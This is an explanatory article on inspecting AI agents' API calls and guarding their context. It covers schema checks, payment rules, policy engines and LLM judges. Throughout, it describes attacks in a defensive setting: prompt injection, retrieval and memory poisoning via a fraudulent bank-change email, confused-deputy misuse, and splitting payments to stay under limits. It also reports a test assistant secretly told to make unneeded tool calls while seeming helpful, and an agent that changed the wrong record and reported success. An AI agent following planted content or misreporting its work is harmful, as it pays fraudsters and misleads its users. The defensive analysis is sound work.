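# Inspecting AI agents' API calls for misuse and checking retrieved content for poisoning

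## API calls, retrieved text and agent memory

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, which ordinary software carries out. Companies connect agents to their systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), sets of commands that let one program read or change data in another. With the right connections, an agent can pay an invoice, email a customer or correct a record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public code that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. A growing share of those tools take actions instead of only looking things up.

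Because agents act through API calls, their errors can result in wrong payments or messages. Some errors occur because the model misreads its task. Others are caused by outsiders, since agents read emails, web pages and shared documents, and anyone who can write to those can try to steer what the agent does next. Two kinds of checks address these errors. Payload inspection examines the values inside an API call before any software executes it. Context-integrity checks control which content may reach the model and which decisions that content may determine.

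### How a request becomes a tool call

For example, a clerk in a company's accounts-payable department might ask an agent to pay an open invoice of 4,800 euros from a regular supplier, whose account on file ends in 1127. The agent can search a mailbox that contains an email, sent in the supplier's name, saying that the account now ends in 9043.

The agent's developers have given the language model a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the fields a request must contain and the values each field may take. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the loop that follows:

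1. The application sends the model the clerk's message and the tool definitions.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments.
3. The application reads out the arguments and runs the operation.
4. The application sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added, and the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools.

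The model only produces text in an agreed format. Code that someone else wrote then turns that text into an action, such as a bank transfer.

For the invoice, the loop might run four times. The agent fetches the invoice, searches the mailbox for messages about it, fetches the supplier's record, and then calls create_payment. The model chooses each call based on the conversation so far rather than following a programmed order, so whatever the searches return can affect the payment.

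The model's context is all the text it works from at a given moment, including the developers' instructions, the clerk's request, the tool definitions and the results so far. Retrieval adds passages from collections too large to include whole. Software splits the company's documents into passages and indexes them, then finds the few that best match a query in wording or meaning and adds them to the context. The basic version of this method ranks passages by their similarity to the query, regardless of who wrote them.

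Memory carries text from one session to the next. A new conversation starts without the old one's text, so an agent that needs to remember a supplier's habits has to write a note to a file or database and read it back later. In Anthropic's design, memory is a tool, and the application executes its reads and writes like any other call. A note based on an email from March can be in the agent's context when it handles a payment in June, long after the email itself is gone from the context.

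When the model writes the payment call, its input is a single text containing the clerk's request, the supplier's record, the email and perhaps an old note. Developers can label the parts, and model makers train their models to give a user's request more weight than a search result, but nothing in the loop enforces that ranking.

### Where a check can sit

Between steps 2 and 3, the model has emitted a call but no software has run it yet. An enforcement point is a component placed there, outside the model, that allows, changes, holds or blocks the call. Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, which the surrounding system must still decide whether to authorise. They assume only that language models are unreliable judges of authority, not that they are malicious.

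An enforcement point can stop only the calls that pass through it. An agent that also has a command line and a copy of the bank credentials can bypass it.

With some tools, the company cannot screen results before the model reads them. Anthropic runs web search and web page retrieval on its own servers, and when a turn uses only tools of that sort, the results normally go back to the model before the company's application receives anything. The company can still inspect a later payment call, but its own code could not screen the web page that prompted the call.

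### Two payments that both validate

The payment tool is `create_payment(supplier_id, account, amount, currency, memo)`. The example below assumes its schema contains the following rules, and compares a call that pays the account on file with one that pays the account from the email.

| Field | Rule in the schema | Payment to 1127 | Payment to 9043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier_id | text in the company's supplier-number format | the supplier's number | the same number |
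| account | text in the bank's account format | account ending in 1127 | account ending in 9043 |
| amount | a number greater than zero | 4800.00 | 4800.00 |
| currency | a three-letter code from a fixed list | EUR | EUR |
| memo | text of limited length | the invoice number | the invoice number |

Both calls pass schema validation, which checks the declared fields, types, formats and ranges, because a thief's account is a real account with a correctly formatted number. A developer could list the permitted accounts in the schema, but that list would duplicate the supplier ledger and someone would have to keep it current.

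Model providers have largely solved the problem of getting the format right. OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes the model's arguments follow the supplied schema, provided the schema stays within a supported subset of JSON Schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a similar guarantee and explains how it works. At each step, the software restricts the model to pieces of text that keep the output valid. With that setting on, the payment to 9043 is well formed every time.

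Basic API protections don't distinguish the two calls either. In *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) divide protections into basic and advanced. The basic ones generally check the connection and the request headers, which identify the caller and the command. These are identical for both calls, because the same agent calls the same command with the same credentials. Only the account field in the body differs. Inspecting the body is an advanced protection. Chandramouli and Butcher warn that it uses processor time and adds delay, so they advise organisations to apply it according to risk. The risk of a payment command clearly justifies it.

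### Three kinds of failure

A call can break the schema, for example by giving the amount as the text "4,800 euros" or by omitting the currency. The validator rejects the call, and the application can return an error so that the model tries again.

A call can satisfy the schema and still be impossible to execute, for example because the supplier number has the right format but belongs to no supplier, or because the bank has closed the account. The API returns an error in these cases too.

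Semantic misuse is a schema-valid call that does not fit the task, exceeds the user's authority or breaks the company's rules, whether through a mistake or an attack. The payment to 9043 is semantic misuse, and it may produce no error. The bank's API returns a success result, the application adds it to the context, and the clerk reads that the invoice is paid.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, drew much the same three-way distinction and ran a pilot to test how much schemas help. They gave a small language model eight software-engineering tasks, such as finding a fault from server logs, with step limits ranging from 3 to 12. The model got the tool descriptions as prose in one condition and as schemas in another. They generated both versions from the same master description so that neither carried more information. On average, malformed calls fell from 5.39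 with prose to 3.72 with schemas, but semantic misuse rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Adding detailed error messages to the schemas changed neither average.

The schemas seem to have mostly moved errors from one category to another, rather than made the agents behave worse. Only a valid call can count as semantic misuse, so a model that writes more valid calls has more chances to commit it. Calls that were valid but failed on execution also fell, from 0.54 to zero. If no call is counted twice, the total was about 6.9 faulty calls with prose and 6.8 with schemas.

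This evidence is thin, however, because the model had only half a billion parameters and completed no task in any condition. A stronger model would presumably make fewer errors of every kind, and the pilot gives no way to estimate the proportion of each. Sigdel and Baral also count useless calls, such as a repeated search, as semantic misuse, so the 3.03 figure includes more than dangerous calls. The two payments above are stronger evidence for looking beyond the schema than these numbers are.

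### How a valid call can be wrong

Most semantic misuse that matters to a company fits one of these descriptions:

- The call names the wrong payee or the wrong object. The payment to 9043 is one example, and deleting the record next to the intended one is another.
- It contains a different customer's data. An email to one customer can have a proper address, subject and body while the body quotes somebody else's balance, left in the context from earlier work.
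- It contains more data than the recipient needs, as when an agent books a courier and sends the whole customer file along with the delivery address.
- The action lies outside the task. The clerk asked for one payment, and the agent also overwrites the supplier's bank details in the ledger.
- Each call is acceptable and the series is not. An agent might pay the same invoice twice, or split 4,800 euros into five payments that each stay below the limit for a manager's approval.

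Checks that look at calls one at a time can miss an attack spread across several calls. Chandramouli and Butcher tell operators to watch for attacks built from a sequence of requests that each pass every validation test. Surapani and colleagues describe the version that worries people most with agents, in which one tool can read confidential data, another can send messages, and together they leak the data.

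API security specialists knew about this kind of abuse before agents existed. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, put broken object-level authorisation first in its 2023 list for APIs. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* illustrates the weakness with an attacker who logs in as user A, changes an identifier in the request and retrieves or alters user B's data. The altered request can still be well formed. Another entry covers sensitive business flows, where excessive use of a legitimate function causes harm. OWASP's example, quoted in ThreatX's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* (2024), is a buyer who takes the entire stock of a sought-after product to resell at a higher price, even though each order looks like a normal sale on its own.

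Agents change who sends the bad request. In the classic case, the attacker sends it, and the server can check whether user A is allowed to access user B's record. Here, the company's own agent sends the payment to 9043, using the company's credentials, on behalf of a clerk who is allowed to pay this supplier. A check on the caller's permissions therefore correctly passes. When an outsider gets a program to use its legitimate authority for the outsider's ends, security researchers call the program a confused deputy.

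### Planted instructions and planted facts

An outsider can attack an agent through its context. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. Retrieval poisoning means planting content in a searchable collection so that a search returns it and it misleads the model. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an agent's lasting memory, where it affects later sessions. Injection describes what the text does to the model, while the two kinds of poisoning describe how the text reaches it, so the terms overlap and a poisoned document may well contain an injected instruction.

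Poisoned text may also contain no instructions, in which case a filter that searches for commands would miss it. One fraudulent email might order the agent to disregard the supplier's record and pay at once. Another might only state that the supplier has changed banks and give the new account number, as many honest emails do. With the second email, the agent pays the supplier's invoice as the clerk asked, but uses a false account number. A closer reading of the email can't show whether the claim is true, because suppliers really do change banks. Somebody has to confirm the change through a channel that the sender doesn't control, such as a phone number already on file.

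Either kind of planting can persist in the agent's memory. Suppose the agent saves a note that this supplier's account ends in 9043. When the next invoice arrives a month later, the note comes back into the context. Unless the agent also recorded where the number came from, it looks like established company knowledge.

A check before a call runs should establish whether the call is acceptable, given the task, the user's authority and the company's rules, and whether the content behind it was entitled to determine it. Fixed rules on values can answer part of the first question, and a second model that compares the call with the task may answer more. The second question requires a record of where each value came from. Surapani and colleagues want the system to determine the available authority and the content's entitlement together, at the moment of the tool call. In the invoice case, the clerk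 has the authority to pay this supplier 4,800 euros, but the account number came from an unverified email, and nobody authorised its sender to choose where the money goes.

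## Writing rules for the values in a call

A few lines of code can stop the payment to 9043 without reading the email. The code looks up the supplier in the company's supplier register, which lists approved suppliers and their bank details, and compares the account in the call with the account on file. The account numbers differ, so the code blocks the payment. A fixed rule like this gives the same result every time, whatever the email led the model to write. But it can only check for problems that somebody thought to write a rule for, and it depends on the register being right.

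### Ranking the tools and standardising the values

Few companies have time to write careful rules for every tool, so it makes sense to start with the tools that could do the most damage, especially irreversible damage. Surapani and colleagues suggest three tiers. Low-risk reads need only narrow credentials and a log. Medium-risk operations get a check at the server. Payments, deletions, external messages and permission changes need fresh approval from a person. One tool can span several tiers, since saving a draft email is much less risky than sending it to an outsider.

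In a busy accounts department, approving every payment by hand would remove most of the reason for having an agent. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who see too many confirmation requests start approving them mechanically. Good rules on the values let a company reserve human approval for payments that look unusual.

Before comparing values, the code should put them into one standard form. A supplier may print its account number in groups of four characters while the register stores it without spaces, and a plain text comparison would treat these as two accounts. Amounts are safest as whole numbers of cents, because decimal fractions can introduce rounding errors. The code should then send the API the same standardised values it checked, because the bank may interpret another version differently.

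### Rules for create_payment

The rules below are for an agent that may pay up to 5,000 euros at a time, and up to 10,000 euros a day to any one supplier, without a person's approval. An open order is a purchase order that the company has not yet paid in full. The check ends at the first BLOCK or HOLD.

```
check_payment(call):
    account = capitals(strip_spaces(call.account))
    amount  = whole_cents(call.amount)

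    supplier = register.find(call.supplier_id)
    if supplier is missing or inactive:
        BLOCK "no active supplier has this number"
    if account != supplier.account:
        HOLD  "account differs from the register"
    if no open order has this supplier, this currency
              and at least this amount unpaid:
        HOLD  "no open order covers this payment"
    if amount > 5,000 euros:
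        HOLD  "above the single-payment limit"

    in one uninterrupted step:
        if total_today(supplier) + amount > 10,000 euros:
            HOLD "above the daily limit"
        add amount to total_today(supplier)
    ALLOW

if any lookup fails or times out:
    HOLD "could not complete the check"
```

The payment to 1127 goes through. The supplier is active, the account matches, an open order covers the 4,800 euros, and the day's total rises from zero to 4,800. The payment to 9043 is blocked because the account does not match.

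The order rule reads three fields together. A call for 4,800 in the wrong currency would pass separate rules on the amount and the currency, but it would match no open order. (A company that pays in several currencies would also convert amounts to euros before applying the limits.)

A useful test is to hold a call if further information could make it acceptable, and block it otherwise. Nobody can properly pay a supplier that doesn't exist, so the code blocks that call. A new bank account may be genuine, so the code holds the payment while an employee phones the supplier on the number already in the register. If the change is real, the employee updates the register. The code should then run all the rules again before releasing the payment, because the day's total or the order may have changed in the meantime.

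The employee also needs more than an "Allow?" button. Surapani and colleagues want an approval request to show the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, and to let the person edit or narrow the action as well as refuse it. Here, the request would show both account numbers next to the email.

If the register is offline, the code cannot complete the check. A payment check should then fail closed, meaning that the payment waits, because letting payments through would give an attacker a reason to knock the register offline. It may be reasonable to let a search of public documentation proceed.

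A company that controls the payment tool can also remove the account field. The model then specifies only the supplier, and the payment software looks up the account in the register. If a bank or software vendor controls the tool, the company may have to rely on the rule.

### Payments that only a running total catches

Suppose the same supplier also services the company's machines under a 24,000-euro order, which the company pays in twenty instalments of 1,200 euros. Another email in the supplier's name asks for all the instalments now, and the agent starts paying them on the same day as the invoice.

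| Payment | Amount | Account matches | Unpaid on the order beforehand | Day's total with this payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 4,800 | yes | 4,800 | 4,800 | allow |
| Instalment 1 | 1,200 | yes | 24,000 | 6,000 | allow |
| Instalment 2 | 1,200 | yes | 22,800 | 7,200 | allow |
| Instalment 3 | 1,200 | yes | 21,600 | 8,400 | allow |
| Instalment 4 | 1,200 | yes | 20,400 | 9,600 | allow |
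| Instalment 5 | 1,200 | yes | 19,200 | 10,800 | hold |

Each instalment goes to the right account, fits within an open order and is far below 5,000 euros. Only the cap on the running total stops the fifth instalment, and four have already gone out by then, so the cap limits the loss but doesn't prevent it.

A daily cap also resets overnight. The agent could pay eight more instalments the next day and the last eight the day after, staying at 9,600 euros a day. A monthly cap would catch this, and a cap on the total across all suppliers would catch an attacker who spreads payments over several of them. The code must check and update the total in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise two agents working at once could both read the old total and both pay.

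Running totals work well for money but less well for information, because an assistant that can read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues checked ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. The requirement met least was a limit on how much information an agent combines, relative to its task. Eight families didn't meet it at all, and the other two, which track where data may flow and how an action came about, met it only partly.

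To enforce such a limit, software would need a measure of what the agent has learned so far and a statement of how much the task justifies it learning. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that computes this in the literature they reviewed. A company can cap the number of records an agent reads in a day, but this is a crude substitute because two records may reveal more than two hundred others.

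### Putting the rules in a policy language

Rules scattered through application code are hard to review, so some systems keep them in a separate policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system for agents. Each Progent rule names a tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and lists conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. When a call arrives, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool before the allow rules, applies the first rule whose conditions hold, and blocks a call that matches none. After blocking a call, it can end the run or ask the user, but by default it returns an error message so the agent can try something else.

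Progent's conditions can check only the arguments of the current call. A rule can require the account to equal a particular number, but other code has to look up that number in the register or add up the day's payments.

Since each task needs different permissions, Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. The model then proposes changes as results come in. A solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. If so, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

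This guarantee does not rule out payments to the wrong account. Suppose the policy at first allows any account, and the model that updates it reads the fraudulent email. If the new policy allows only 9043, Progent would apply it without approval because it removes permissions, and the only payments still allowed would go to the wrong account.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These reductions came even though the researchers had set Progent to approve every proposed expansion. The rate reached zero only when a person reviewed the policies or wrote them by hand. *Extending the Formalism and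 Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cautions that Progent's guarantees depend on hand-written policies being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes in writing them.

A company can also use a general policy language. In Cedar, an open-source language for application permissions that came from Amazon, the account rule and the daily limit might look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"create_payment", resource)
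when {
  context.account != context.account_on_file ||
  context.paid_today + context.amount > 1000000
};
```

The application looks up the account on file and the day's total, and passes them to Cedar with the call, giving amounts in cents. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the application has to decide which denials become holds. Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages don't suit agents, whose permissions may need to change during a task. That objection is weak for limits like these, which should stay the same whatever the agent is doing.

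Other rules set the order of calls. For example, a company could require the agent to fetch the supplier's record before paying. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that combines such rules with limits on arguments. It builds the rules once from a written manual and the tool schema, then reuses them for every task. When it blocks a call, it returns advice that names the missing step or supplies corrected arguments.

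### Typed action contracts

A separate policy can stop matching the application it protects. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) therefore put the rules inside the application. Each operation has a typed action contract, a declaration that contains an input schema, a permission test, a validation function and the code that carries out the operation. The schema and validation function come from the same definitions that the application uses for its human users, so the company maintains only one set. For the invoice, `check_payment` would be part of the validation function.

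The agent sees only the actions that the current user may perform. If an action's permission test crashes, the agent doesn't see that action. Before executing a call, the system tests the permission again, checks for missing fields and runs the validation function. Sensitive workflows also wait for the user's confirmation.

Sohail and Haider tried this in a customer-management system with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They wrote 25 tasks, most designed to provoke errors, and ran each once with the protections on and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off.

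| | Protections on | Protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Time per routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe changes affected the wrong record. In one task, the user asked to update John's phone number when the system held three clients named John. Without the protections, the model picked the wrong one and reported success. The user had permission and the data was valid, so the application's other checks passed. With the protections, the contract returned all three candidates and the user chose one.

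Better error messages seem to explain part of the difference in completed tasks. When validation listed the missing fields, the model asked the user for them and finished in one round. After a generic failure message, it guessed and took three rounds to succeed.

However, there were only two wrong-record errors. Both occurred in the unprotected runs, but that would happen about one time in four even if the protections made no difference. Sohail and Haider also switched off all three protections together, so their results don't show the effect of each one. Even with the protections on, the system asked for clarification in only three of four tasks with ambiguous names. The case of the three Johns is more persuasive than the totals, because code can reliably detect that a search has returned three people.

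### Scanning arguments for known attacks

Rules about suppliers and orders require knowledge of the business, but some attacks look much the same in every company. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an interceptor built to catch those attacks. Aegis collects the text in a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nested data, and compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories. The patterns cover, for example, database queries with a hidden second command, file paths that lead out of a permitted folder, and phrases typical of prompt injection. Aegis then applies any policies that the company has added. It blocks calls that break a policy, holds high-risk calls for a person to review, and allows the rest.

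In March 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in their test set:

| Type of attack | Number |
|---|---|
| Database commands | 11 |
| Prompt injection | 11 |
| Operating-system commands | 8 |
| File paths | 7 |
| Sensitive files | 6 |
| Deeply nested text | 3 |
| Data theft | 2 |

It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 ordinary calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that contained an OR condition, which resembles a common attack. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, negligible next to the second or more a language model usually takes to respond.

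Yuan and colleagues built the attacks from known techniques, much the same ones the patterns target, so the perfect score mainly shows that the patterns work as intended. None of the patterns checks whether the payee is correct. An account number ending in 9043 doesn't look suspicious, so Aegis would presumably allow the payment unless the company had added its own rule.

Aegis did less well when Dang (2026), who developed a competing system, tested it on three workflows from Agent Security Bench in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*. Overall, 12.8% of attacks succeeded, but the rate was 35% for attacks that tried to steal data over several steps. Dang attributes this to Aegis not tracking the order of calls within a session.

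### Learning the normal sequence of calls

Dang's own system, Praetor, learns the usual order of calls from records of the agent's ordinary work. It stores each tool with the three tools the agent used just before it. If a customer-service agent has always read a ticket, written a summary and then sent an email, Praetor stops it from sending an email straight after reading the ticket.

Praetor also learns limits for the values at each step. For a number, it accepts anything between the smallest and largest values in the records, with 5% leeway at either end. For text, it converts each value into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts new text if its list is close enough to the average of the old ones. This test works poorly for account numbers, because one wrong digit matters but hardly changes the meaning. Dang found that 18% of texts altered with synonyms got past the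 limits. Requiring an exact match with past values in sensitive fields cut this to 0.4%, but only if someone had listed every sensitive field.

On the same three workflows, 2.2% of attacks succeeded against Praetor, and it caused 2 of 100 ordinary tasks to fail. Attacks succeeded against it more often when the agent's steps varied more, at rates of 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent.

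Praetor can treat a legitimate change of workflow as an attack, because neither appears in its records. When Dang replaced 20% of the agent's tools, the share of ordinary tasks that failed rose from 2% to 24%. After an update with 350 sequences that people had approved, it fell to 3.8%. Dang estimates that the review would take an analyst 8.75 hours, and a tired analyst could approve an attack by mistake. Praetor also relies on its original records containing no attacks, so a company has to collect those records somewhere that outsiders can't reach.

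*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a similar system that also records where each argument came from. Iyer (2026), in *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection*, instead discarded the content and trained a detector on sequences of nine markers, such as "tool call", "arguments" and "result". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 at recognising hijacked tool calls, a kind of attack absent from its training data. A detector based on keywords and behaviour patterns scored 0.39. Iyer used only simulated records, and the marker sequences of real attacks may not differ so clearly from those of ordinary work. The payments to 1127 and 9043 would produce identical markers if the agent took the same steps before each.

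### How rules go wrong

Rules fail when the records they rely on are wrong. If the supplier has changed banks and nobody has updated the register, `check_payment` holds a payment to the new account and allows one to the old account. If the agent can edit the register, a fraudulent email could lead it to change the account there and then make a payment that `check_payment` would allow. An agent that makes payments should therefore not be able to change bank details.

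Permissions and lists of approved destinations can become outdated too. An early version of Sohail and Haider's system worked out a user's permissions once per session, so it missed later role changes. If the company lets a web domain on its approved list expire, a stranger can register it, and the rule will keep allowing the agent to send data there.

Faulty rules are usually easier to notice than missing ones, which may cause no visible failure. One of Sohail and Haider's contracts lacked default values for two fields and caused five validation failures in a row before they fixed it. Progent blocks calls by default, which helps because a forgotten permission stops legitimate work and somebody complains. If a system allows calls by default, the first sign of a missing rule may be a wrong payment.

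Free text is the hardest value to write rules for. A rule can limit the length of the memo in `create_payment`, but it can't verify that a payment described as the "final instalment" really is the last one. A pattern can find a string shaped like a card number in an email, but whether the number belongs there depends on the email's recipient and purpose. Companies can reduce the problem by replacing free text with fixed choices, or with templates that software fills in from the right record. Where the agent has to write freely, a person can read the text, or a second language model can compare it with the task.

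## Judging whether a call fits the user's task

When fixed rules can't settle whether a proposed call fits the user's task, a second language model, known as an LLM judge, can compare the call with what the user asked for. But the judge makes mistakes, and if an agent makes thousands of calls, it is likely to misjudge some of them.

In May 2026, Cisco researchers El Helou, Ryder and colleagues published one such system, CASA, in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*. They worry that an attacker may control the application that runs the agent, which could then alter any message because all of them pass through it. CASA sends all this traffic through a separate layer that runs five fixed checks, and adds an LLM judge for attacks the checks miss.

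### Five checks on the messages

1. Tool definitions: CASA stores the descriptions that the tool server first supplied and compares them with the ones the application sends to the model. Otherwise the application could swap the descriptions of two banking tools, and the model would request a transfer when the user wanted a balance.
2. Requests: CASA blocks a tool call if the model's last reply didn't ask for one. A company can exempt tools that its application legitimately calls by itself.
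3. Tool names: the tool that the application calls must be the one the model named.
4. Arguments: the values in the outgoing call must match the ones the model wrote.
5. Results: the text that the application passes back to the model must match what the tool returned.

The fourth check would detect an application changing 1127 to 9043 after the model wrote the payment call. But if the fraudulent email leads the model itself to write 9043, the number doesn't change afterward and the check passes.

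El Helou and colleagues illustrate this gap with a bank customer who asks for a balance. A malicious application adds a line to the model's instructions telling it to transfer 100 to another account first, and the model requests the transfer. The customer loses the money even though all five checks pass: the tool definitions are genuine, the model requested the call, the name and arguments match, and nobody has altered a result.

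### Extracting the task and matching the tool

CASA's judge works in two stages. First, a model reads the conversation and condenses the user's request into a sentence or so. Its instructions are to leave out anything that only the assistant proposed, even if the user replied "thanks", and to follow the user's latest instruction where two conflict. Then the authorisation server, which grants access to tools, sends this summary and the requested tool's name and description to a model, which answers whether the tool is appropriate.

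The split keeps confidential conversations away from the authorisation server and gives the second model less to read. But the matcher may block a tool the user needs if the extracted sentence omits part of the request, or allow a harmful tool if the sentence includes something the user never asked for.

In the bank example, the extracted task should be to check a balance. A transfer tool doesn't help with that, so it is reasonable for the matcher to refuse it.

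The matcher would approve both invoice payments, to account 1127 and to account 9043, because it never receives the account number. In both cases, the extracted task would be to pay the supplier's open invoice of 4,800 euros, and the requested tool, `create_payment`, pays suppliers. El Helou and colleagues describe their semantic layer as also covering the model's choice of parameters, but the matcher they tested compares the task with only the tool's name and description.

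The matcher's instructions are also lenient. It is told to label a tool appropriate if the tool helps with any part of the task, and inappropriate only if the tool is completely unrelated. A tool that edits suppliers' bank details might well count as related to paying a supplier.

### How often CASA's judge was wrong

El Helou and colleagues tested the judge on three datasets. ASTRA, the simplest, pairs a written task with a tool from one of 12 business tool servers. Its test set has 935 pairs. Five language models labelled the pairs, and five people reviewed those with doubtful labels. The researchers kept a disputed pair only if all five reviewers agreed on it, which probably removed many of the hardest cases for a judge.

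The second dataset, Augmented, turns such pairs into 3,242 test conversations, many with distracting details. In one, a user wants to remove a mistaken link between two software issues and mentions the number of an unrelated web page. An irrelevant tool takes such a number as input, and the assistant calls that tool in some versions of the conversation.

For the third dataset, Multi-Agent, language models played the user, the assistant and the tools in 1,870 test conversations. To produce irrelevant calls, the researchers secretly told the assistant to use a particular tool while appearing helpful. For example, when one user asked for help removing a file from a code repository, the assistant asked for a notification ID, supposedly for the same task, and then dismissed the notification.

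The table gives two error rates for each model. The wrongly allowed rate is the share of irrelevant calls that the judge let through, and the wrongly blocked rate is the share of relevant calls that it stopped. (El Helou and colleagues call a wrongly allowed call a false positive, a term that other papers use for a false alarm.)

| Model used as judge | ASTRA: wrongly allowed / blocked | Augmented, multi-turn: wrongly allowed / blocked | Multi-Agent, multi-turn: wrongly allowed / blocked |
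|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 2% | 2% / 4% | 10% / 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% / 2% | 9% / 3% | 13% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 15% / 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% / 0% | 12% / 0% | 20% / 2% |

In the hardest setting, the judges let through 10 to 20% of irrelevant calls and blocked 1 to 7% of relevant ones. The two models that blocked the fewest relevant calls let through the most irrelevant ones, so the models differ partly in how strict they are. El Helou and colleagues conclude that such judges are not yet enough on their own for long, high-stakes tasks. Newer models may do better.

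The rates in a real company could also be worse. The judge's input ended at the first tool call, so it never included a search result or an email, and the tests can't show whether a poisoned document would mislead the judge. Each test also covered only one tool request. In real work, a request that looks irrelevant by itself may be a necessary step, such as searching a mailbox before paying an invoice. Some conversations were also unrealistic, because the simulated user slipped out of its role in about a fifth of those that GPT-5.2 generated.

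### Judges that read the values

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated environment where an agent can rehearse its calls before making them for real. Its validator runs fixed schema checks, then uses a model to compare each argument value with the tool's written description. For example, if the description specifies a stock ticker, "Apple Inc." is valid text but the wrong value, because the ticker is AAPL.

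Depending on the model, the validator caught 63 to 71% of these semantic errors and accepted every correct value. This is consistent with its instructions, which are to accept a value when in doubt.

Gecko's validator would still approve the payment to account 9043, because the number fits the field's description. A judge can flag the payment only if it has something to compare the number with.

One possibility is the user's request. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a model answer five questions about each call:

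- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Does the action risk irreversible harm or the disclosure of private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the request justify the arguments?

A fixed policy then determines from the answers whether the call is allowed. In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund 1,500 dollars to Bob, but a note planted in her transaction history contains instructions to send the money to Eve. Alice's request justifies using the payment tool but not sending money to Eve's account, so the policy denies that payment.

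The invoice is harder because the clerk named a supplier and an amount but no account, so the request alone doesn't justify paying either 1127 or 9043. MetaPermit's model also receives earlier tool results, so it might detect that the email contradicts the supplier's record, or it might treat the email's explanation as valid. The `check_payment` rules resolve the question with a lookup.

A judge is more useful for the instalments in the earlier example, where a second email asks for early payment of a separate order. The first four instalments satisfy every rule in `check_payment`. But if the clerk asked only for the invoice, a judge that compares the call's values with that request has good reason to stop the first one. The likely results are:

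| Check | What it compares | Payment to 9043 | First unrequested instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASA's matcher | the task with the tool's name and description | passes | passes |
| Gecko's validator | the values with the tool's description | passes | passes |
| MetaPermit | the values with the request, with earlier results in view | uncertain | denied |
| `check_payment` | the values with the register, orders and limits | held | passes |

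Another option is to turn the request into exact rules. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, in which a model writes code for the user's task and the software derives rules from that code for values such as the amount and recipient. PAUTH blocked all 634 calls that strayed from the task. In one version of the test, 29 tasks left a value open or defined it only indirectly, and PAUTH asked the user about it. It would presumably ask the clerk about the account too, and the clerk would need to see the number in the register to answer well.

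Gecko can also judge a whole rehearsal against a checklist that a model draws up from the task. For tasks that change data, the list includes a check that nothing outside the user's request changed. This could catch an agent that pays the invoice and also overwrites the supplier's bank details. The judge recognised 96.7% of successful attempts when the calls ran on real tools and 91.3% when the tools were simulated. It recognised 87.5% of failed attempts in both cases. However, a simulated supplier record would contain an invented account number. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest running read-only tools for real and simulating only the tools that change something.

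### Why most alarms would be false

Misuse is presumably rare in ordinary work, so even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are misuse, and the judge has Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates from the hardest CASA test, wrongly allowing 10% of bad calls and blocking 7% of good ones.

| | Judge allows | Judge raises an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
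| Misuse | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Good calls | about 9,291 | about 699 | 9,990 |
| All calls | about 9,292 | about 708 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of about 708 alarms are real, or 1.3%. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are misuse, *a* the wrongly allowed rate and *b* the wrongly blocked rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*]

When *p* is small, *b* matters most. A judge with GPT-5.4's rates, which misses 15% of misuse and wrongly blocks 1% of good calls, would catch eight or nine misuses and stop about 100 good calls, so about 8% of its alarms would be real. It would miss slightly more misuse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raise far fewer false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, a judge that catches nine misuses could stop only nine good calls, a wrongly blocked rate of about 0.09%.

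The figure of 10 misuses in 10,000 calls is an assumption. The true rate will differ between companies and will rise during an attack.

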